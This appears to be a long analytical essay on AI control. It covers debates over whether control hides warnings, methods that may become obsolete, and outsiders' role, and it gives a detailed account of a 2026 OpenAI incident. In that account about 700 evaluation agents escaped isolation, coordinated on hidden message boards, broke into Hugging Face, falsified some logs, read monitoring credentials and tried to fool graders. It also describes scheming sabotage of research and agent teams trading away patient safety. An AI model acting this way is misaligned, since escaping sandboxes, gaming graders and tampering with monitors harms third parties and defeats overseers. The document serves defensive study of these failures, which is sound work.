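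Scheming models might sabotage safety research more than capability research, because capability research has clearer measures of success and is harder to fake. But a scheming model's successors might threaten it as much as they threaten people, so it might have little reason to help build them. Control can make AI labour safer, but it provides more time only if the company chooses to slow down or to use that labour for alignment.

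Eight months after this exchange, Wentworth noted that neither side had argued the central question of whether scheming in early AI is unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems. Researchers could address part of this question by giving a strong model alignment problems whose answers the organisers know but the reviewers don't, and telling the model to sabotage its work in half the runs.

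If reviewers accepted many wrong answers from the honest runs, Shlegeris should want more money for checking research in general. If they caught the honest mistakes but missed the sabotage, Wentworth should value control more highly. Either result would probably overstate how well reviewers could check the alignment of a superintelligence, because a problem with a known answer is likely to be easier to check.

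### Safeguards that hide the warning

Kulveit (2025) argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* that control could do harm. Society already has many ways to resist a takeover by a single agent, so most of the AIs that control would stop would probably have failed anyway. They would have failed publicly, in a moderately large accident that pushed governments to act. If control catches the attempt first, the company announces that its safety systems worked, and the accident that would have prompted governments to act never happens.

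Kulveit compares this to a dam that holds back the yearly, five-year and ten-year floods, but not the fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the large flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. Similarly, a company might give a model more access, or deploy a stronger one sooner, because its safeguards have handled everything so far. One commenter on Kulveit's essay read OpenAI's safety principles as not ruling out continued internal use of a model that the company knows is misaligned.

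Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give a more general version of the argument in *AI Safety*. They assume that AI will eventually fail, that a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. On these assumptions, safety work does more harm than good. The first assumption is the easiest to reject. If safety measures delay failure long enough for someone to solve alignment, failure is no longer inevitable.

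Greenblatt replies to Kulveit that most of the dangerous strategies would never produce a useful accident. An AI that starts an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company, or quietly spoils alignment research, does nothing the public would notice. Without monitoring, nobody would find out until it was too late. Greenblatt also expects a scheming AI to avoid obvious damage until it has a plausible chance of winning, so people waiting for a medium-sized disaster could get a very large one instead.

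Catching the AI early also gives the company evidence to study. Greenblatt told Filan in *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* that he hoped a company would stop, tell the world and reconsider, though he said this might be too optimistic. Even a company that carried on could find out how close the attempt came to succeeding. It could also let the model continue in a sandbox, as though it had escaped, to see what it would have done.

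Kulveit answered that it matters who gets the evidence. A safety team that catches its own model has evidence the public doesn't, and Kulveit doubted that any company would shut down over it. Kulveit also thought that even quite smart AIs may be bad at hiding, in which case more of them would fail visibly than Greenblatt expected.

Events in 2026 gave each of them some support. The Hugging Face attack hit another company, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it private. OpenAI then paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Altman said the slowdown came from a series of research observations, not one decisive event (杨, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*). In September, OpenAI paused again after an incident that its own monitoring had caught within minutes, though the first accident had already put the company on alert.

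On secret sabotage, Greenblatt has the stronger argument, because stopping it doesn't deprive the public of a warning. The worry about false assurance remains, but a company can reduce it by publishing the attempts it catches and stating which models its safeguards have never been tested against. Kulveit would have less reason to worry if several companies did this and changed their plans after incidents that hurt nobody outside the company. Greenblatt would have more reason to worry if only public accidents change companies' plans, or if each new safeguard leads companies to give models more access than the tests justify.

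### Methods with a short life

Even people who want more control work disagree about how much of today's work will last. At the 2026 control conference, Bhatt warned that two changes could make current techniques obsolete. One is the loss of readable reasoning, which has already begun to some extent. The other is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after deployment.

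*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference keynote, points out that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, unchanging model. At present, the developer controls the final version of a model. It trains it, adds safety training, tests the result and deploys that same version. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes what happens when the developer loses this control.

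Suppose an agent has worked in a company's sales department for six months and has learned from every deal. Its rewards came from closing sales, so it may have become more manipulative, as people in sales sometimes do. Testers evaluated the agent before deployment, when it had none of this experience. They could invent a memory for it, but they would struggle to imitate months of connected events. They could also retest the agent every few weeks, but that would cost much more.

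Monitoring becomes harder too. If the agent learns from the monitor's verdicts, the company is in effect training it to get past the monitor. If many agents share one memory, bad aims that develop in one could spread to the rest.

These problems are much less serious if the agent stores what it learns as text and can't drift far from the tested version. A reviewer could then read the memories, and the company could delete them. So whether continual learning makes control obsolete depends partly on a design choice that developers have yet to make.

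Some control work would remain useful even if models' reasoning became unreadable or models kept learning during use. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach whether or not anyone can read its reasoning, and a company that has practised shutting down its agents can do so whatever they have learned. Monitors that read reasoning and tests that assume a fixed model are the most vulnerable to these changes.

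Methods can also be useful without lasting forever. *ControlConf 2026* reports that several speakers at the conference used a fast scenario in which superintelligence arrives only about a year after AI that automates coding. A safeguard that worked throughout that year would have done most of what it was needed for. But if it stopped working halfway through, there would be little time to build a replacement.

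Another reply is that control already justifies the effort by limiting ordinary mistakes. This is a good answer to the charge of obsolescence, because a monitor that saves several teams' data this year was worth building even if the company scraps it next year. It does not answer Wentworth, because nobody expects mistakes like a deleted folder to cause an existential catastrophe. It is also limited practice for handling future models that plan around their monitors, since today's misbehaviour is mostly accidental and work on it does not transfer cleanly to them.

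Researchers could test how likely current safeguards are to become obsolete by repeating their best safeguard tests with the reasoning text removed, and then with agents that have built up months of memory. If the safeguards still stopped nearly all attacks, critics should worry less. If they stopped far fewer, defenders should move money from reasoning monitors to work on barriers, internal states and recovery.

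### Whether methods or willingness are scarcer

The opening talk at the same conference raised the possibility that the field already has enough safety techniques and that companies are unwilling to use them if that means giving up capability. Redwood Research's original case for control made the related claim that controlling early transformative AI needs no fundamental research breakthroughs. If the field does have enough techniques, another paper on monitoring may achieve less than persuading one company to monitor everything.

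*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a hypothetical company in a rush that talks about AI risk but where only ten employees take scheming seriously. These employees can add safeguards as long as this causes the company less trouble than firing them would. The safeguards can use only a little of the company's computing budget, perhaps 3%, and must hardly affect anyone else's work, or the company will remove them.

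Several commenters thought this too optimistic. Ten people among 1,000 researchers might expect 1% of the computing, but one commenter, drawing on experience at Google, guessed they would get 0.3% because the company would value their work less than other research. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, 1% is $100 million and 0.3% is $30 million. The same commenter thought useful safety work was possible even with the smaller budget.

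The commenter's bigger objection was that almost anything useful affects other people's work. Production systems are complicated, and even a small change can break something that only just works. The main exception the commenter could imagine was reviewing agents' logs afterwards. This fits what companies have done since. OpenAI's first monitor for its coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended.

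Safety teams face other obstacles besides money and speed. Information spreads poorly by default in any fast-moving company with 1,000 or more people, so a safety team may not know which projects to watch. Managers might also learn to avoid hiring people who worry about misalignment, because those people keep causing delays. One commenter who had spoken to many safety researchers after they left AI companies said most had found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere.

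The Hugging Face attack gives some support to the view that willingness is scarcer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company already had monitoring tools that could detect what a model intended to do. It had not applied them to the evaluation that went wrong because it underestimated the system. 杨 reports that researchers took about a week to discover the attack. A better monitor would not have helped if OpenAI had not used it either. But Pachocki describes a misjudgement, which is different from being unwilling to use the tools.

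After the attack, OpenAI became much more willing to accept delays for the sake of safety. In August its executives would not estimate how long the new safety procedures would delay its work, so they had accepted a delay whose length they didn't yet know. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that in September the company chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". A company's willingness can therefore change within weeks, while some research takes years, which is a good reason to have methods ready before anyone asks for them.

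Some areas also lack reliable methods. Companies already know how to monitor more of their agents, limit permissions and rehearse a shutdown, and mostly need to decide to do so and fund it. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to detect sabotaged research or to oversee a model whose reasoning is unreadable, and companies couldn't develop one quickly even if they were willing to try.

A willing company could help settle the dispute by giving its control team whatever it asked for over six months, then inviting a strong red team to attack the result. If the safeguards held, people who want more research should put more effort into getting other companies to adopt them. If the safeguards failed despite these resources, people who blame the companies should accept that the field still lacks methods. An easier test is whether companies publish their monitoring coverage. This would take very little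 effort, so if they continue not to do it, a shortage of techniques can't be the reason.

### What outsiders can do

Outsiders can do much of the research, but they can't install anything it produces. The table shows roughly where each kind of work can happen.

| Work | What outsiders can do | What needs the company | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test settings | Build them and try them on public models | Run them on unreleased models with the real safeguards | Computing and specialists' time |
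| Monitors and probes | Develop them on openly available models | Fit them to its own models and connect them to all activity | Computing, and delays if they block actions |
| Permissions and sandboxes | Build prototypes | Change the systems that its engineers use | Engineering time and slower work |
| Human review | Study how well people catch sabotage | Decide who may see secret projects and act on alerts | Staff time and some secrecy |
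| Emergency shutdown | Design exercises | Give somebody the power to stop a job | Interrupted work |

Building test settings, to which Greenblatt would give about a third of control resources, is among the easiest projects to do outside AI companies. Some other research depends partly on the companies. For example, Redwood Research thinks that outsiders could do most of the work on removing dangerous knowledge from models, but that companies would have to measure how much ordinary ability their own models lose. Experiments on how well engineers notice sabotage are also most informative when the participants already rely on agents in their work at an AI company.

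Outsiders can sometimes do work that requires inside access if a company lets them in. In the three-week exercise at Anthropic, METR (2026) found vulnerabilities, produced records of agents carrying out hidden attacks, and ran a small test of how well models think up attack strategies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also collaborated closely on METR's wider study of whether agents could start rogue deployments, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. All of this depended on the companies' consent, which a careless company has less reason to give.

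Shlegeris therefore wants outside researchers to produce work that a small team inside a careless company could adopt without much help. If such a company were clearly ahead, more responsible rivals might do more good by developing safeguards for it to copy than by perfecting their own. The safety team should handle the complicated parts so that other engineers hardly have to change how they work. A monitor that runs on existing logs would meet this standard, but a new permission system for every agent would not, even if it performed well in tests.

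## Where the areas depend on each other

A monitor that runs on existing logs is easy to adopt, but it helps only if the logs are complete and somebody acts on its alerts. Most areas of AI control depend on others in this way, so a company can do well in one area and still gain little because another is weak.

The table lists the main dependencies. A dependency runs in both directions if weakness in either area makes the other less effective.

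| Area | What it relies on | Reason | Both directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Deciding which models to trust | A monitor that lets harm pass on purpose gives false reassurance | Yes: monitoring records help show which models deserve trust |
| Monitoring | Security, for complete logs | A monitor can judge only what reaches it, and an agent that can edit the record can hide its actions | Yes: monitors can show that an agent is testing a barrier |
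| Auditing | Monitoring | People can examine only a tiny share of the activity, so flags largely decide what they read | Yes: audits of unflagged work show what the monitors miss |
| Incident response | Monitoring | Nobody can stop an action they hear about a week later | No: a monitor raises the same alert whether or not anyone acts |
| Incident response | Security | Staff need to know where an agent is running and have controls it can't reach | Yes: incidents show which barriers need repair |
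| Testing | Security | A test of hacking ability can do real damage if the model gets out | Yes: staged attacks find holes in the isolation |
| Every claim of safety | Testing | A week without alerts could mean good behaviour or a monitor that doesn't work | Yes: the other areas supply realistic cases to test |

When two areas depend on each other, it can be hard to know where to start. For example, a company needs tests to decide whether it can trust a model as a monitor, but it may want a trusted model to grade thousands of test runs. Grading by hand is slow, but people can grade a sample of a few hundred runs and check the model's grades against their own.

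### From coverage to harm prevented

Suppose a company monitors 95% of its agents' activity, its monitors flag 90% of the harmful actions in that activity, and the company has an 80% chance of acting in time on each correct flag. It would then stop about 68% of harmful actions (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684).

Almost a third of the harmful actions get through, even though each of the three figures seems respectable. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the monitors never examine 50, examine but miss 95, and flag another 171 that the company doesn't stop in time.

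The company can also use these numbers to decide what to improve first. If it halved its chance of acting too late, it would stop 77% of harmful actions, compared with 72% if it halved the monitors' misses and 70% if it halved the unmonitored activity. It should therefore speed up its response before improving its monitors.

The calculation assumes that harmful actions are as common in monitored activity as in unmonitored activity. If half of them happened in the unmonitored 5%, the company would stop only 36% of harmful actions. This could happen without any agent looking for the gap if the company has left some of its riskiest work unmonitored, as OpenAI had in July 2026.

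### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software, and many of the tasks were probably impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

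The agents were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI would score them. They believed that a grader would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, and they wanted to fool it. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in. Its own account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, gives these dates:

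- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** after heavy agent traffic crashed an internal service, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.
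- **8 July:** agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.
- **11–13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company had much of the information it needed, but not in one place. One team had seen agents using the message board weeks before the 5 July incident, while the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

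OpenAI's two kinds of monitoring failed for different reasons. The security tools covered some of the activity and raised alerts, but the company did not respond strongly enough. The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations, where they were needed most.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the reasoning monitors OpenAI had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour using what it learned from the incident. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and that step failed in June.

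OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking because they would have interfered with measuring what the models could do. A monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff would not have interfered, so the test doesn't justify leaving one out.

The table shows what happened in each area and what OpenAI changed or planned to change afterwards.

| Area | Before and during the break-in | OpenAI's changes |
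|---|---|---|
| Trust and testing | Failed: one of the models had become more likely to probe its surroundings during training, and OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards | Alignment tests for internal models too, and thresholds for intervening during training |
| Security | Failed: agents in separate sandboxes could all reach one shared service, which had unknown flaws | Two separate layers of network isolation, with no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work |
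| Monitoring | Partly absent: security tools raised alerts, but nothing monitored the agents' reasoning | Mandatory reasoning monitors for tool-using training and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Auditing | Too late: OpenAI reviewed the training runs in depth only after the incident | More audits aimed at kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests don't cover |
| Response | Failed: the warnings did not lead to a lasting stop | Clearer rules on when to escalate and on who can stop or restart work |

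In June, responders needed a reason to stop the evaluation, but under the new response rules they are expected to pause the work after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers an alert. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds in the industry for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so other companies could usefully copy the 30-minute rule.

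These changes cost money, since the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a run needs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Even with the changes, OpenAI responded too slowly in the September incident, taking hours to stop the job.

### Layers that fail together

One of OpenAI's main conclusions was that a company needs several independent safeguards. The agents had separate sandboxes, but many of the sandboxes shared a credential for an internal service, so adding more sandboxes of this kind would not have made the agents any more isolated.

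The benefit of layering safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose a company has three layers of safeguards, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of harmful actions get past all three (10% × 10% × 10%).

Now suppose a shared cause, such as a broken logging system, disables all three layers 5% of the time. Each layer still misses 10% of harmful actions overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of them the rest of the time. The chance that all three miss an action is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5%. The company would expect one in 1,000 harmful actions to get through, but about 50 would.

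A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the total miss rate at about 5%. A much worse layer that missed 30% of harmful actions, but didn't share the weakness, would cut it to about 1.5%. A company with several good monitors may therefore gain more from a mediocre safeguard of a different kind than from another good monitor.

Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss 10%. The company has to run the same attacks against all of them and count how many get past every layer. The tests also have to include interruptions to the logging system, the shared cause, because without them the three layers will look independent.

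### What the layers may share

*One model family.* Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, and the July attack shows how widely this can happen. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. A few agents refused to take part, so the copies did not all behave identically, but there were far too few refusals to stop the attack.

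The investigators then had a similar problem. The AI agents that analysed the transcripts for them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. The model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

This is a practical reason to be cautious about using strong models as monitors, which is already disputed. Even a model from another developer might not be fully independent of the model it monitors, since developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods.

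Monitors, auditors and incident responders may all use the same log of what an agent did. If the log is wrong, they can all reach the same false conclusion, and their agreement will make the conclusion more convincing.

Wijk and colleagues found false records of some of the agent's actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could have missed subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had restarted.

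OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring. It says that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that reach its monitors and graders. The two accounts may refer to different records, but they are hard to reconcile without knowing which ones. A company can reduce this risk by keeping a second record outside the agent's environment, such as a log of its network traffic, and checking whether the two records agree.

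Several automated layers may send their alerts to the same few reviewers. If a week of false alarms has exhausted those reviewers, it makes little difference how many layers flag an action. In June, one mistaken decision by on-call staff was enough to waste a correct alert, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that tiredness caused the mistake. Automatic pauses help because they take effect without waiting for a person to act.

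*Agents that maintain their own safeguards.* If agents write or repair the software behind the sandbox, the logs and the monitors, they could weaken all three at once, either by accident or deliberately. If they did it deliberately, they might have changed the monitor that should catch it.

The July incident came close to this, although no one had given the agents such a job. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, which had raised an alert less than three hours earlier. The credentials might have allowed the agents to interfere with later alerts.

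OpenAI now plans to use its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems, but those models may miss the same weaknesses as the models that wrote the software. People should therefore approve changes to the monitoring software, and outsiders should do some of the security testing.

Researchers know little about how often real safeguards fail together. Taylor lists this among the most promising subjects for safety researchers, who could study which monitoring methods are likely to fail at the same time or get worse for the same reasons. Companies with several monitors could start now by comparing which staged attacks each one misses.

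### When each agent leaves safety to the others

Layers can also weaken each other when everyone assumes that safety is somebody else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving the same job to either a single AI agent or a team of agents, using five Claude models, and comparing how much safety the single agent and the team each gave up to meet a business goal.

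In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but it could not do both. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which comes to at least $1,080 per patient across the group.

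The teams, each with one manager and eight programmers, mostly gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. But the same model had the smallest gap of the five models, three points, in recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a good result on one task will carry over to another.

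In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Across the models, single agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more cases than the teams' programs. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to about four points. This fits their explanation that responsibility became diffuse, with each agent sticking to its own part. The explanation was much weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

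Code review did not consistently close the gap, whether agents reviewed one another's work, each programmer had a dedicated reviewer, or the manager reviewed everything. This was true even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but wasn't reliable either.

Teams did better when one programmer was the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. They did best when the manager also wrote a document setting out what the system had to do to be safe. In the sepsis task, having a lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, and having both a lead and a document raised it by about 32. The document seems to have worked mostly by making the agents more cautious, since it did not make them test more.

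This evidence is useful to companies that build things with teams of agents. It also gives some reason to doubt that adding AI reviewers will make a system safe, because each reviewer may approve one part while nobody checks how the parts work together.

The study is weaker evidence about layers of monitors. Its agents were cooperative, so it can't show how well reviewers would catch an agent that was hiding something. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model, and teams with mixed models might behave differently. A monitor also only has to decide whether to flag something, so it has less room than a programmer to treat the problem as outside its task.

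Monitors could still become less careful if they expect another layer to catch their mistakes. Researchers could easily test this by giving a monitor the same transcripts twice, telling it once that it is the only check and once that three more reviewers will follow. If it misses more when told about the other reviewers, companies should avoid telling their monitors about the other layers.

The safety lead also doesn't transfer directly to AI control. An agent that can change every file is very useful if it is honest, but control tries to limit that kind of access for untrusted models. A company could instead let the lead inspect everything and stop work, but require a person or a trusted model to approve its changes. It could also give the job to a person. OpenAI's decision to name who can stop and restart work applies the same remedy using people.

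### Whether to build containment or detection first

Because the areas depend on each other, people disagree about where a company should start. Some would start with containment, meaning the barriers and permissions that limit what an agent can do. Others would start with detection, so that the company at least knows when something is going wrong.

The case for containment is that a barrier can work without anybody understanding the agent, and it acts faster than a person answering an alert. OpenAI received warnings before the July break-in and still didn't stop the agents, which supports this case. More warnings might not have led OpenAI to stop them either.

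Some of the damage also involved ordinary security failures. Green (2026) points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that after the service crashed in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Basic maintenance might have prevented that part of the incident.

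The case for detection is that every barrier has flaws nobody has found yet. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown weaknesses in a connected service. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, while their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind. RAND warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

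Agents can also do harm without breaking out of their sandbox. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes hacking tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. None of these actions required an escape, because the agents had more access than their task called for.

This example supports both sides, since a monitor might have noticed what the agents were doing, and narrower internet access would have prevented much of it. Sabotaged safety research is a better argument for detection, because an AI can sabotage research without any forbidden access.

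Other people would start with the model itself. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says that the AI safety community has largely treated these events as a crisis for alignment, and looks for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. OpenAI has some evidence that changing a model's behaviour can help. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its public products made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same hacking evaluation. This is an impressive result for such an easy change, but instructions would offer little protection against a model deliberately working against the company.

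The order probably matters less than either side suggests, because a company can put basic barriers in place before it runs a model. It should block internet access by default, give each agent its own credentials and fix known flaws. Deciding what to fund next is harder. If a company already has decent barriers, detection and response seem the better use of its money, since unknown flaws will remain and some harmful work never crosses a barrier. A company with poor barriers would get more from improving them.

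Companies could test this by replaying each past incident twice in a sealed environment, once with better barriers but the old monitoring and response, and once with the old barriers but better monitoring and response. OpenAI's estimate that its new monitors would have given more than a day's warning covers part of this comparison. OpenAI would also need to know how far the same agents would get against its new isolation, and how often staff would stop them after an alert.

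Past incidents could be misleading, because the company has already fixed the weaknesses they exposed. A fairer test would give two teams the same budget and six months to protect similar systems, one through containment and the other through detection and response. A red team that hadn't seen either system would then attack both, trying to steal model weights and to sabotage research. If containment stopped more of both kinds of attack and disrupted ordinary work about as much, it should come first. If it stopped the thefts but not the sabotage, the order would depend on which the company has more reason to fear.
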